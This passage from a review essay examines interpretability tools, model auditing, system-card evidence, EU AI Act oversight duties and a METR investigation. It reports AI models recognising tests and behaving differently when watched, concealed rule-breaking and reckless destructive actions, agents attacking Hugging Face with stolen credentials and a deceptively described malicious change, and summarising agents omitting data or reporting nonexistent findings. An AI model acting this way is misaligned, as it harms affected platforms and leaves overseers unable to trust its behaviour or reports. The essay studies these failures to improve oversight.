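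The method used to train in a quirk made a large difference to how hard it was to find. In the most realistic method, the researchers mixed the quirk into the data for a stage of the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards in a short burst, which often made it harder to find. It was generally much harder still to find in models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model. No simple ranking of the other methods held across quirks, tools and types of model. Szablewski and colleagues got so little useful signal from sparse autoencoders that they left them out of the main results.

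These models have only about a billion parameters, so larger ones could behave differently. But AuditBench supports the same conclusion, since models trained on documents were easier to audit there. Sheshadri and colleagues adopted document training from the 2025 game, so the game's three successes may be weaker evidence about models that pick up a bad aim during ordinary training.

### Behavior that nobody planted

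Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested the tools on behavior that arose on its own. In one example, a user showed Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, code containing a random-number function whose two inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". Given 10 and 2, the function returned numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. When an AI agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in one of 30 attempts, so the original names had evidently caused it.

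The researchers collected thousands of such experiments and turned them into a prediction test:

1. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 reads the conversation and a proposed change to the prompt.
2. It estimates the probability that the change would alter how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points.
3. In some conditions it can first consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder, up to five times.
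4. The researchers compare its estimates with what happened when they made the change.

None of the three tools helped. On Gemma, they changed the AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the settings, and no change exceeded its margin of error. The result was the same when agents running on OpenAI's and Google's models made the predictions. Karvonen helped develop activation oracles, and his three co-authors helped develop natural language autoencoders, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

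The tools' output usually included both the cause and the behavior but almost never connected them. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 percent of the changes that had an effect. The agent had to infer causes from ideas that appeared near each other. An accurate probe has the same weakness, since it doesn't show what causes a behavior either.

Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviors are easier to audit than ordinary mistakes because they activate concepts unrelated to the prompt. If a researcher has trained a model to guard a secret word, for example, the word may be active in the model during an unrelated conversation. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually already in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out.

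The test covers a case where interpretability tools aren't needed, since anyone who can change the prompt and rerun the model can get the answer without them for one or two dollars per investigation. The tools are most needed where such experiments are impossible, and they might do better or worse there. Karvonen and colleagues also had to exclude tools that intervene on activations, because using them would come close to running the experiment itself. Their result is therefore not evidence against activation patching.

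Karvonen and colleagues also dispute a common defense of unreliable tools, that the tools at least suggest ideas to check. They took the four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used natural language autoencoders to explain odd behavior, described only the behavior to two older Claude models, and asked for five possible causes. In every case and for both models, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six attempts out of ten.

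This seems to contradict Sheshadri and colleagues, who found that thinking of the right hypothesis was the hard part. But their agent did not know what the odd behavior was, while the older Claude models had a description of it. A tool may be more useful for finding a fault than for explaining the cause of one the auditor has already found.

### Interpretability in Anthropic's system cards

A system card is a report on a model's abilities and risks that the developer publishes when releasing the model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, was the company's first to include evidence from mechanistic interpretability. Anthropic used this evidence to examine whether the model behaved well partly because it recognized tests. The model took no harmful action in 100 staged scenarios that gave it opportunities to misbehave, such as a chance to delete incriminating files.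 But in more than 80 percent of them, it wrote about being tested.

Anthropic's researchers trained a sparse autoencoder and compared the model with an earlier version from the same training run. Several features related to fake or fictional content had become more active on such tests. They then chose 14 directions that might represent the idea of being tested. Ten came from the autoencoder and four from pairs of sentences such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario." The researchers suppressed each direction in turn and repeated the test.

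In every case, remarks about being tested appeared less often in the model's output. With some directions suppressed, the model also began to take harmful actions, in at most 8 to 9 percent of the scenarios. Suppressing ten random features at the same strength produced no harmful actions, so disturbance alone probably doesn't explain them. The older Claude Sonnet 4 took harmful actions in about 11 percent of the same scenarios without any interference.

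Harmful actions rose from none to one or a few in 50 in scenarios about sabotaging research, but stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime.

The 8 to 9 percent figure does not estimate how the model would behave if it believed a situation was real. It is the highest of 14 results, and the researchers adjusted the strength of the interference to get a large effect without garbling the answers. They also acknowledged that a direction might mix the idea of a test with ideas about good behavior, and that the interference might have damaged the model's reasoning.

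Anthropic partly addressed the concern that suppression had created an effect that does not occur naturally. In 1,000 answers that the earlier version gave without suppression, the features predicted good behavior slightly better than chance. Anthropic calls this relationship weak, but it held even when the model had said nothing about a test.

An auditor could have learned from the transcripts alone that Sonnet 4.5 often recognized when it was being tested. Interpretability work added evidence that this recognition affected its behavior. Anthropic concluded that the recognition explained some, but not all, of the model's improvement over earlier models, and that its tests needed to be more realistic. It also recommended making white-box audits a standard part of pre-release testing. The system card does not say that the findings changed the decision to release the model, and its explanation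 of how Anthropic chose the safeguards is about tests of dangerous abilities.

Anthropic continued the practice in 2026. *Section 4a*, an outsider's summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports internal signs of rule-breaking and concealment during harmful actions, even when the model's written reasoning showed no such signs. It also describes a new 24-hour period of alignment testing before the model became available in the company's own agentic tools. In June, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. Such evidence may not justify the word "aware", because a feature related to rule-breaking could be active when the prompt merely describes a rule. Šekrst and Geld raise this objection to inferring beliefs from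 activations.

Models' ability to recognize tests also remains a problem. Anthropic reported in its card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did.

Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom work at Anthropic, note that the cards use interpretability on questions that nobody can answer independently, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. This makes it hard to know how far to trust the tools, and most of the examples in the cards carry a warning. One response is to build a test model whose suspicions researchers already know. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) takes this approach. The researchers ask an activation oracle whether the model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, and they present the two options in both orders because the oracle may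 favor whichever comes last.

### What outsiders could verify

Outsiders could check Sonnet 4.5's behavior more easily than its internals. Some organizations had access to the model before release, and the card cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that it was not especially good at recognizing tests when asked to. But Anthropic's own researchers ran the experiments on activations. Orgad and colleagues note that most interpretability methods need a model's weights and activations, which companies usually keep private for the powerful models that raise the most concern.

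Most readers can therefore only judge whether the conclusions follow from the published results. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* attempts this for a later model. It argues that the card underestimates how often the model recognizes tests, and that the AI systems evaluating the model came largely from the same family, so they may share its assumptions. It does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. Such critics can point out a weak inference but can't rerun the experiment to check whether it was wrong.

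### Simpler methods and the pragmatic program

An auditor with limited time has to ask whether a simpler method would work. In AuditBench, black-box tools did better than white-box ones. In Karvonen and colleagues' study, reading the conversation alone worked as well as reading it with help from the activations. Simpler methods also often did better at steering language models in AxBench. Sparse autoencoders have done poorly in several of these comparisons, including the MIB benchmark's test of finding known variables.

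Results like these strongly support Nanda and colleagues' pragmatic program, in which researchers keep whichever method does best on a task that stands in for a safety problem, even if it doesn't study the model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues justify their own test similarly. Its answers have no practical use in themselves, but they argue that if a tool fails on questions whose answers researchers can check, it deserves less trust on questions they can't.

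The weak point is the resemblance between the task and the real problem. Szablewski and colleagues showed how much a tool's score can depend on the way researchers build the task. Barez and colleagues count the fidelity of such stand-ins among the field's open problems. They also distinguish the pragmatic program from an ambitious one that seeks complete mechanistic understanding. The argument for the ambitious program, put together from their survey and from Orgad and colleagues, goes roughly like this:

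1. An auditor sometimes needs to establish that a model has no hidden aim, which is harder than finding one.
2. Tests of behavior can't establish this, because a model might behave well only when it recognizes a test.
3. A partial account of the internals can't establish it either, because the aim may lie in the part that nobody has explained.
4. Only a much more complete account could.

Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 illustrates the third step. The researchers compared features and found none related to deception or secrecy, but said this did not conclusively rule out deception.

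The first three steps are convincing, but they don't show that a complete account is achievable. Researchers have not fully explained how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, and that model is tiny by today's standards. A supporter of the pragmatic program can accept that nobody can currently rule out hidden aims and still prefer tools that find more of them. The disagreement is partly about time. If developers will release powerful models long before anyone can explain one completely, auditors need whatever works in the meantime. But if funding goes only to such tools, auditors may never be able to rule out hidden aims in a model.

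### Auditors as users

AuditBench, *The Model Organism Lottery* and *Would this change your answer?* all use a language model as the auditor. This makes the experiments easy to repeat, and AI agents may well do much of the auditing in future, but the results don't show how human auditors use the same tools. The 2025 game involved people, but it had only four teams and no comparison group, which limits its value as a user study. The closest controlled experiments are older and used other kinds of model. In Adebayo and colleagues' study, for example, 200 people rated programs that identify dog breeds.

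Auditors, like radiologists who use a diagnostic program, need to rely on their tools appropriately. An activation oracle can give a confident answer that is wrong, so the auditor has to decide which answers to pursue. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) is the first study of how to assign useful confidence levels to those answers. It compares five methods on four oracles, using test models that conceal secret words, and proposes a decision rule for auditors. The rule is based on tests of oracles, so the study doesn't show whether it improves auditors' decisions.

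Schemmer and colleagues' procedure would suit an experiment on this. Auditors would examine a model without the interpretability tool and write down what they suspect, then use the tool and revise their list. Researchers could count how often the tool led auditors to add a true suspicion or drop a false one, and how often it led them to do the reverse. The set would have to include some models without hidden aims, because an auditor who reports a hidden aim in every model can't help a company decide which one to release.

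## What each field offers people who oversee AI

Human oversight of AI depends on the person using a single output, the operator who can stop a running system, the auditor, and the regulator who enforces the rules. Any of them may have to notice that a system has gone wrong, but they need different knowledge and have very different amounts of time to get it.

### Four overseers

| Overseer | What they must find out | Time available (rough) | Closest evidence |
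|---|---|---|---|
| User, such as the radiologist | Whether to accept this output | Seconds or minutes | HCI experiments on reliance |
| Operator | Whether the system is behaving abnormally, and whether it is safe to stop it | Seconds to hours | Research on monitoring chains of thought, which rarely involves operators |
| Auditor | Whether the model has a fault or a hidden aim | Days to months | Interpretability and auditing research, much of it with AI agents as the auditors |
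| Regulator | Whether a company has followed the rules, and whether its evidence is sound | Months or years | Little from either field |

How long an auditor needs depends on the question. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR, which evaluates AI systems, acknowledges that a full outside investigation of an AI agent's misbehavior, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months. A narrower investigation can establish basic facts sooner.

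Suppose the X-ray program also reorders the hospital's waiting list by itself, and one night it moves 40 patients with suspected pneumonia to the bottom. The operator has to recognize that this is abnormal and know that the hospital can safely go back to the old list. He can look for the cause after switching the program off. In most HCI experiments on explanations, participants judged single answers, and most auditing studies examined models that were not in service, so neither shows how well an operator would handle this situation.

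The regulator may never use the model. In July 2026 the European Union's AI Office gained powers to request information from providers of general-purpose AI models, run evaluations and impose fines, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes. The office can also impose daily penalties to make a company give correct and complete explanations during an inspection. But officials need both a test of faithfulness and access to the model to tell when an explanation is incorrect.

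These overseers can use one another's knowledge, so research on the model's internals can help a radiologist who never sees it. An auditor who uses that research to discover that the program misreads images from an old scanner can have the hospital put a warning on the radiologist's screen and set an alarm for the operator.

### Whether oversight requires interpretability

A common argument for interpretability goes like this:

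1. People cannot oversee an AI system unless they understand it.
2. They cannot understand a capable system unless they know how it works internally.
3. Interpretability is therefore necessary for oversight.

The philosophers Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend something close to the second premise. They think most XAI research follows a divide-and-conquer strategy, with one method for each kind of user and question. Each method can answer its own question, but the answers together do not explain how the whole system works. They argue that people need such an explanation to predict what the system will do with inputs unlike any it has processed before.

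Kästner and Crook use the example of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the internet. Researchers found that sticking a written label on an object could make CLIP misclassify it. For example, it classified an apple labeled "phone" as a phone. An airport scanner with the same weakness might miss a labeled weapon. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted this weakness, and that a saliency map highlighting the label would not explain why the label outweighed the apple. Researchers found the explanation inside the model, in units that respond to both images and text.

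Kästner and Crook also give evidence that such knowledge is attainable. Olah and colleagues studied a circuit that detects curves in GoogLeNet. It has more than 50,000 adjustable numbers, but the researchers could describe what it does in a few sentences. One of them then used that description to set the weights of an artificial curve detector by hand, and the artificial detector responded to test images much as the original did. This is a strong check on an explanation, although a curve detector is a very small part of what an overseer would need to understand.

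The argument is weak because "understand" can mean two things. Kästner and Crook quote a 2021 draft of the EU's AI law, under which overseers should "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of a high-risk system. A person can know these without knowing the system's mechanism, much as a pharmacist can know a drug's safe dose and side effects when nobody is sure how the drug works. If the first premise requires only this kind of understanding, it is plausible, but the second premise is harder to support. If it requires knowledge of the mechanism, the second premise is almost true by definition, but the first becomes doubtful, because the operator who restores the old waiting list has overseen the program successfully without knowing why it failed.

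People can learn much about a model's limitations from black-box testing. Zech and colleagues tested their pneumonia classifier on images from Indiana and found that it did worse there. Even CLIP's weakness is easy to demonstrate with an apple, a pen and a piece of paper, once someone thinks of the test. Knowing a model's internals can help people think of the right test and explain its result, but they can run the test without that knowledge.

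Users sometimes need even less. Someone who can check a route through a maze, or look up Einstein's birthplace in a trusted encyclopedia, does not need to understand the AI system that supplied the answer. This is the clearest counterexample to the argument, but it applies only to answers that people can check with reasonable effort. The radiologist often has no such check when she has to decide.

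Kästner and Crook's reply to testing is that nobody can test every input. The arithmetic supports them. Suppose an auditor tries the X-ray program on 3,000 images and finds no dangerous errors. If the true error rate were 1 in 1,000, she would still have about a 5 percent chance of seeing none:

(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

She can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, but at a rate just under that, a program that reads a million images a year could still make almost 1,000 dangerous errors. To rule out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence, she would need about three million images. Her calculation also assumes that the test images resemble the ones the program will read in use, and that the program behaves the same way during testing. Some language models recognize tests, so an auditor of those models can't take the second assumption for granted.

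Interpretability may not be able to fill the gap. In response to the worry that large models are too complex, Kästner and Crook say that researchers can look for recurring patterns and need not explain every parameter. That may be enough to predict many failures, but a partial account cannot rule out a rare failure or a hidden aim.

They also consider whether researchers can explain models as fast as companies build them. They hope that findings about one language model will carry over to others, since developers increasingly use similar designs. If the work is still slow, they see an advantage in the delay, because governments could require some mechanistic explanation before anyone adopts a consequential system, which would give democratic institutions time to respond. Under this proposal, a lack of good explanations counts against using the system. Overseers' need to understand the internals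 does not make a partial explanation good enough.

The argument is therefore weak for a user who can check the answers and for an operator deciding whether to stop a system, but much stronger for an auditor looking for rare or concealed behavior. Kästner and Crook's conclusion is closer to this than to the three-line version. They call the study of internals a necessary complement to testing, want to keep other XAI methods, and accept that the extra effort may be justified only when the stakes are high.

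### Noticing, understanding and acting

HCI research also suggests why it matters to oversight, which fails unless someone notices a fault, understands what it means and acts correctly. A better detector therefore achieves little if people can't use its warnings.

In an invented example, a hospital group uses an auditing tool that flags 80 percent of faulty models. Its reviewers understand 50 percent of those flags, and they act correctly on 70 percent of the ones they understand. The share of faults they correct is:

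0.80 × 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.28, or 28 percent

If interpretability researchers improve the tool so that it flags 95 percent of faulty models, the share rises to about 33 percent. Even a tool that flagged every faulty model would raise it only to 35 percent. If HCI researchers instead improve the display so that reviewers understand 80 percent of the flags, the share rises to about 45 percent.

The calculation assumes that improving one step leaves the others unchanged and that all faults are equally serious. It also assumes that reviewers never find a fault without the tool or fix one they have misunderstood. The first assumption is the most doubtful, because the faults that only a better tool can find may be subtle and harder to explain. If reviewers understood fewer than about 42 percent of the new tool's flags, they would correct fewer faults with it than with the old one.

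Improving either step by a given proportion raises the number of corrected faults by the same proportion, so the comparison reverses when detection has more room to improve. Suppose the tool flags only 30 percent of faulty models and reviewers understand 80 percent of the flags. Doubling detection to 60 percent would double the number of corrected faults, while perfect understanding would raise it by only a quarter. This may be the more realistic case for hidden aims, since the agent in AuditBench succeeded in only about a third of its audits when its only tool was ordinary chat.

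The example also ignores false alarms. Suppose the hospital group is checking 1,000 models, 20 of them faulty, and reviewers have time to investigate 50 flags chosen at random:

| | Original tool | More sensitive tool |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty models flagged | 16 of 20 (80%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Sound models flagged | 98 of 980 (10%) | 196 of 980 (20%) |
| Faulty models among the 50 investigated, on average | 7 | 4 |

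The more sensitive tool finds more faults, but reviewers who use it correct fewer of them because they spend more of their time on sound models. Ranking the flags by seriousness could change this result if the ranking were accurate.

False alarms also matter to the claim that people have to understand a fault. The hospital group could reject every model that the original tool flags. It would avoid 16 of the 20 faulty models without anyone having to understand the flags, but it would also reject 98 sound ones. That may be a good policy when there are plenty of other models to choose from, but it is a poor one for a hospital that depends on a particular system, and it does not help anyone repair the fault.

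So the HCI argument, like the interpretability argument, is too strong as a claim about all oversight. It holds best where people have to judge each warning. The weakest step then determines which field's work would help most, but few studies measure all three steps with the same people and the same faults.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act gives some of these people legal support. It distinguishes a provider (the supplier in the X-ray example), who develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market, from a deployer (the hospital), who uses it professionally. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which fall into two main groups. Annex III lists uses such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as many medical devices.

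Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", as reproduced in DATUREX's *Art. 13 AI Act*. Providers must also give deployers instructions that cover matters such as the system's purpose, accuracy and limits.

Article 14 is about the people whom a deployer assigns to oversee the system, so it covers both the radiologist and the operator. As set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

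- properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The final wording, "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", is weaker than the draft that Kästner and Crook quoted. A supplier could probably meet much of it by reporting error rates for each scanner and patient group, without explaining the model's circuits. The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what people should take into account.

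Article 14 also requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, and it sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch. In experiments, people often accepted mistakes that they had ample opportunity to notice. A regulator could check whether oversight is effective by asking for an experiment that mixes wrong outputs with correct ones, which is a standard HCI method.

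Article 86 gives people affected by certain AI-based decisions, such as a loan refusal, a right to an explanation, even if they don't oversee the system. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of most kinds of Annex III system, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 86* requires a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. For example, a bank might have to explain that a credit score decided the matter and a clerk only confirmed it. The article does not expressly require an explanation of how the model computed the score. It also covers only Annex III systems, so it would probably not help a patient whose X-ray was read by a program that counts as high-risk only under the rules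 for medical devices.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed some of these duties, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. Articles 13 and 14 now apply from December 2, 2027, to Annex III systems and from August 2, 2028, to Annex I systems. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A private hospital could therefore keep using an older, exempt X-ray program for years.

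It is less clear when people can use the right in Article 86. The regulation does not list the article among the postponed provisions, so it still applies from August 2, 2026, the date that Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gave consumers before the delay. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply to Annex III until December 2027. The exemption for older systems also seems to cover the whole Act except its bans on certain practices. Read literally, these provisions could leave a rejected borrower with a right that covers almost no systems yet, though a court could decide otherwise.

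### More than people can read

Stop buttons and rights to documents help only if someone can find the problem in the records, and there can be a lot to read. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One person spending 30 seconds on each would need almost 15 weeks of full-time work to look at them all.

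The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording what one agent did and the reasoning it wrote. Many were millions of tokens long (tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes). Even if each transcript had only one million tokens, one person reading at an ordinary pace would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading, and used roughly $400,000 in computing credits. METR says it could not have done the investigation in that time without the agents. But the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and often didn't highlight the most important findings. The investigators still had too much to read, and they had to trust much of it without checking.

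Some of that trust was misplaced. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. For example, one agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with a harmless-sounding description to Hugging Face's code. The agent that summarized the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive.

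Another reason for caution was that GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. METR found no case in which the model lied in its analysis, but could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators.

Asking another AI system to check the first can make matters worse. When the investigators had a second agent review the malicious change to Hugging Face's code, it suggested that the first summary might have overstated the problem. The two agents ran on the same model, so they may have shared a bias. A model from another company might make different mistakes, but people would still need evidence that it did.

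HCI researchers could plant known errors in an AI system's summaries and test how well people catch them. Linking each claim to the passage that supports it should make checking easier, although METR's investigators found that short passages were hard to interpret without a lot of context. Interpretability researchers could look for signs of deception in the activations of the model that writes the summaries, but their tools are unreliable enough that someone would have to check those results too.

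Eventually a person has to read some of the original records. Investigators can plant transcripts with known problems and count how many the AI reader reports, which measures its performance on problems they have thought of. They can also read a random sample of the transcripts it called harmless. If they read 60 and found nothing wrong, they could be fairly confident that no more than about 5 percent of the transcripts it called harmless had problems. Out of 1,300 transcripts, that could still be about 65. If only one of the 1,300 contained something dangerous, the sample would have less than a 5 percent chance of including it.
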